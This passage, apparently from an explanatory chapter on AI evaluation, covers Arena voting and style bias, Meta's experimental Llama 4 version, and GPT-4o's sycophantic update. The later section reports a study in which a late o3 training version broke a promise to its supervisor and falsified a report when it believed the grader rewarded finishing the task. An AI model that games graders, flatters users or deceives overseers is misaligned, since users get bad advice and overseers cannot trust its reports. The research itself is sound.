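When the cheaper model also fails more often, the choice depends on what a failure costs. Suppose one model charges $1 per task and succeeds 60% of the time, while another charges $2 and succeeds 65% of the time. If each failure costs the user F dollars, the average costs per task are 1 + 0.40F and 2 + 0.35F. The cheaper model is better if a failure costs less than $20. If a test can detect failures immediately, the user can retry the cheaper model. If the attempts are independent, one retry after a failure raises its success rate to 84%, at an average price of $1.40 per task.

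Retrying is much less useful for advice about a fever. A newborn's parent may not find out that the first answer was wrong until the baby is seriously ill, so the accuracy of that answer matters much more than its price.

### When a reversal matters

One could object that the choice of test makes little practical difference because rankings mostly agree, and some evidence supports this. The Intelligence Index and the Vals Index both rank Neon above Opus 5.5, and Opus 5.5 above OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. When Artificial Analysis changed how it calculated AA-Briefcase ratings, the ratings changed but the order of the models stayed largely the same. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions in AA-Omniscience had a correlation of 0.991.

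Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index that places old and new models on one scale of ability. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of answering a question correctly depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. A single score for each model is a useful summary if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

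This evidence supports broad comparisons better than close ones. The 0.991 correlation is between two sets of questions from the same test, scored by the same rule, so it doesn't show that different criteria agree. Correlations are high partly because the models range from very weak to very strong. If 86 models are spread over 100 points, disagreements of three points barely lower the correlation, but they can rearrange the top five. The comparison between the two indices covers three models that Google chose to present.

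The top model also differs from one ranking to another. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Intelligence Index when the model came out in early 2026, but it trailed on GDPval-AA and was seventh for coding on Arena, a ranking based on public votes.

Some reversals are too small to matter. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so a two-point lead amounts to little more than one task. If a model attempts each task once and passes about half, its score has a standard error of around six points. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which reduces the noise but doesn't make up for having so few tasks. When two models are only two points apart, a user can reasonably choose on price.

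A reversal matters more when the test that reverses the order resembles the user's own work, or when the two models make different kinds of mistakes. The gap between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini is an example. A user would find it hard to notice a two-point difference in accuracy, but would soon notice 49 more wrong answers in every hundred questions.

A clinic choosing between the chatbot that always gives A and the one that always gives C would learn more by testing both on 100 past patient questions than by comparing their places on a public index. It would first have to decide how many needless questions about age it would accept to avoid one dangerous answer. If its doctors rated the chatbots equally good on 80 of the questions and preferred the second chatbot's reply on 15 of the other 20, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

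## Votes and automated judges as both measure and reward

Suppose a public website shows voters two replies to the fever question. Both give answer A (rest, and see a doctor if it lasts), but one is a single sentence and the other adds headings, a bulleted list and a cheerful get-well wish. If voters prefer the second, the model that wrote it moves up the site's ranking. A developer who wants a higher place can train on such votes, or release whichever version of its model wins the most of them. The votes then shape the next model as well as measure the current one, and the longer, more cheerful style can become the default even though the advice is the same.

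### How an arena turns votes into ranks

The best-known site of this kind is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A user types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind most reward models, to these votes, but it scores language models instead of individual answers. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, this lets Arena rank two models that were never compared directly, provided that a chain of comparisons with other models connects them.

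The site's operators, then a research group called LMSYS, wanted to know how much of a model's score came from its style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes adding style to the formula:

log-odds that X beats Y = strength of X − strength of Y + γ × difference in style

LMSYS estimated γ and the strengths together from the votes. It used four style measures: length, headings, bold text and lists. It divided the difference between two replies on each measure by their total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500. The coefficient for length was 0.249, and the other three were between 0.019 and 0.031. If the coefficients are per standard deviation of these scaled differences, as is usual, a reply with a length advantage of one standard deviation over an otherwise equal rival would win about 56% of the time.

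| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After controlling for length, three models that had shared sixth place ranked 4th, 11th and 18th on the same votes. The adjusted ranks aren't necessarily the true ones, because longer replies can also be better. If a reply about a fever is longer because it lists warning signs, the adjustment removes some of the credit for that useful advice.

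Arena later added emojis and tone to the controls. Replies with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Grok-3 fell in the adjusted ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. The replies also differed in content, so tone may not account for the whole lead. But when β is low, even a much smaller lead can make one style the default.

The French government runs a similar site, which had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. The site builds a leaderboard from the votes and also publishes them for uses that include RLHF and DPO, so a vote used to rank one model can also be used to train another. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) warn in *compar:IA* that voters may favour replies that are longer, more confident or fuller of emojis, that faster models may have an advantage, and that some people may vote without reading both replies. They base these warnings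 partly on other research and haven't measured the effects in the site's own votes.

### The version of Llama 4 that voters saw

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417. Meta's announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download. Arena's operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version "to optimize for human preference" (the programmer Simon Willison quotes both statements). They added the downloadable version to the ranking, and on 12 April it stood 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025).

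heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. Meta had also put "Experimental" in the model's name, and a Meta vice-president denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmarks. The drop to 32nd may exaggerate the difference in quality, because the scores of neighbouring models were often very close. But anyone who chose Maverick for its advertised score got a model that voters liked much less. The experimental version did worse when Arena controlled for tone and emojis, so part of its appeal was stylistic.

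### Choosing a model by its votes

Singh and colleagues examined records of about two million Arena votes and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before the Llama 4 launch. Arena didn't require developers to publish the scores of versions they never released. Choosing the version with the best score is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models, and it raises the published score.

One is luck, because a score still has a standard error of roughly 6 points after 3,000 votes, so the best of 50 identical models would look about 14 points better than it is. In its reply to the study, Arena estimated the effect at around 11 points and said it disappears as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave a much larger effect, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena fairly objects that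 the size of the simulated effect depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ.

Voters may also really prefer one version. New votes don't remove this advantage, because a version that won by using more emojis will keep winning. Arena sees helping developers find their best models as a benefit of testing. It is a benefit if voters prefer the version that serves users best, but a cheerful style can win votes without improving the advice.

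Singh and colleagues also tested what developers might gain by training on Arena data. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model and compared them with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged the responses.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
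| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed flat or fell slightly. Arena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed test with a model judge, so the result doesn't show how much human votes would change. Still, it shows that a developer can make a model do much better on one kind of prompt, with one kind of judge, without improving it in general.

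Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Most of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data. Arena objected to a different figure, the study's share of about 9% for open-source models, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Much of that disagreement is about definitions, because adding the study's separate 29.7% for models with downloadable weights to its 9% gives almost the same total as Arena's.

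Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the public release. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer who wants a score listed before release must now confirm in writing that the public model will be identical. Developers may still test several private versions, and Arena shares conversations from those tests with them to help them improve their models.

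Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more biases that the site found in 2026, when it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Voters favoured the reply on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both.

In June 2026 Arena also launched a ranking of agents based on user behaviour, such as downloading a file or asking for a retry. These signals can also have faults. The first version of the ranking's steerability score counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. Arena changed the score in September.

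### The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable replies.

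An invented example shows how a small change in weight could do this. Suppose the main reward is 0.2 points higher for an honest reply than for a flattering one, while user ratings are 0.6 points higher for the flattering reply. The honest reply leads by 0.04 if ratings make up 20% of the total reward, but the flattering reply leads by 0.04 if they make up 30%. According to the theory of sycophancy amplification, even a small lead can change the usual answer when β is low.

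OpenAI's automated tests had looked good before launch, and the small share of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no launch test specifically for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the positive results from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were a weak check because, much like the new reward, they measured whether people liked the replies. A model that had learned to win thumbs-ups by flattering people would probably do well on both. The expert testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the numbers.

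Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more hands-on testing and an optional trial phase for users. Its posts don't report a version trained without the thumbs-up reward, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from that reward.

### What automated judges prefer

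People also have trouble separating confidence from accuracy. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to write either assertively or cautiously, then compared crowdworkers' judgements with their own more careful checks. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive text. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, although that doesn't show which caused the other. If a reply about fever recommends twice the safe dose of paracetamol, a hurried rater could therefore be more likely to miss the error when the reply sounds confident.

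Replacing people with model judges doesn't solve this. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) found no correlation between model judges' preferences and more concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. They conclude that the judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

A reward model can pick up such a preference from very little data. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) reports that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to create a significant preference for a format.

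One possible safeguard is to have judges score accuracy, style and other qualities separately. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring each quality separately significantly improved model judges' ratings, particularly on accuracy, but didn't significantly improve crowdworkers' ratings. A likely reason is that a crowdworker who doesn't know the safe dose of a drug can't tell whether an answer gets it right, even when scoring accuracy alone.

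A model judge may also favour text that resembles its own. Adding a judge from another company, as Anthropic did in its political test, is a sensible way to check for this bias, but it can't reveal a bias that both judges share, such as one towards tidy lists.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model trained on a judge's scores may simply pick up the style that scores well, or it may learn to seek reward by working out what each judge rewards. These two outcomes are hard to tell apart as long as the judge rewards what developers and users want.

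Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users' by changing what it believed about them. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, and fine-tuned two copies of a model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing Python code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies wrote code in the style their documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preferences rather than the users'. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because a model might recognise the test and change its behaviour.

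They applied this to four versions saved during a reinforcement learning run, without safety training, for OpenAI's o3. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two of those three. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

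The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
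|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief changed the early version's rate by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. In one example from the late version, the model recalled that leadership treated any broken promise as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, made the promise and then broke it. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

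In the right-hand column, the late version broke its promise less often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This is also worrying, though less obviously, because a developer who ran only that test would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

This is good evidence that later versions depended more on their beliefs about the grader, because the researchers changed those beliefs directly. They also looked for other explanations, such as later versions learning the documents better, but none accounted for the trend. However, the results come from one training run and mostly from coding, and the released o3 also had safety training. When the researchers tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party, it usually identified the right party, but it was wrong about the model trained to please the user on three of four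 tests.

The o3 run also didn't use public votes for training, so the study doesn't show that votes produce the same behaviour. If they did, a model might give answer C when it predicted grading by a physician's rubric, and answer A when it predicted a vote from a user who dislikes waiting to see a doctor.

### The case for votes

Style can have value in itself. A chapter of the RLHF Book on the publisher Manning's site argues that style is bound up with the information it conveys, and attributes Llama 3's high Arena scores to its more entertaining personality. If training makes models more fun, it argues, "that is delivered value". A worried parent may also find warm, clearly laid out advice easier to follow. Voters also ask their own questions, including many that no expert would think to put in a rubric.

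Rubrics aren't a safe replacement for votes, since in the Scale AI experiment on medical answers the rubric score rose while accuracy fell. Votes also measure more than how appealing an answer is. Hosking and colleagues found that overall ratings reflected six of the ten kinds of error they studied. Refusals to answer counted most, and factual errors counted much less.

The defence is most convincing for qualities readers can judge at once, such as clarity and tone. It is weaker for medical advice, where a voter may not learn for days whether resting was the right choice. OpenAI made a similar point about GPT-4o, writing that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

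Style control helps someone reading a leaderboard, but it doesn't change the votes. A developer who trains on the raw votes still rewards length and cheerfulness unless they correct for both separately, as DeepSeek-AI did for length by matching the lengths of chosen and rejected answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time, but its adjustments don't change the votes either.

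Developers can also keep some measures out of training. If a model has learned to write cheerful lists because voters like them, physicians who check only its medical advice can tell whether that advice got worse. This check is less reliable for a model like the late version of o3, which could behave well on any test it treated as rewarding good behaviour.
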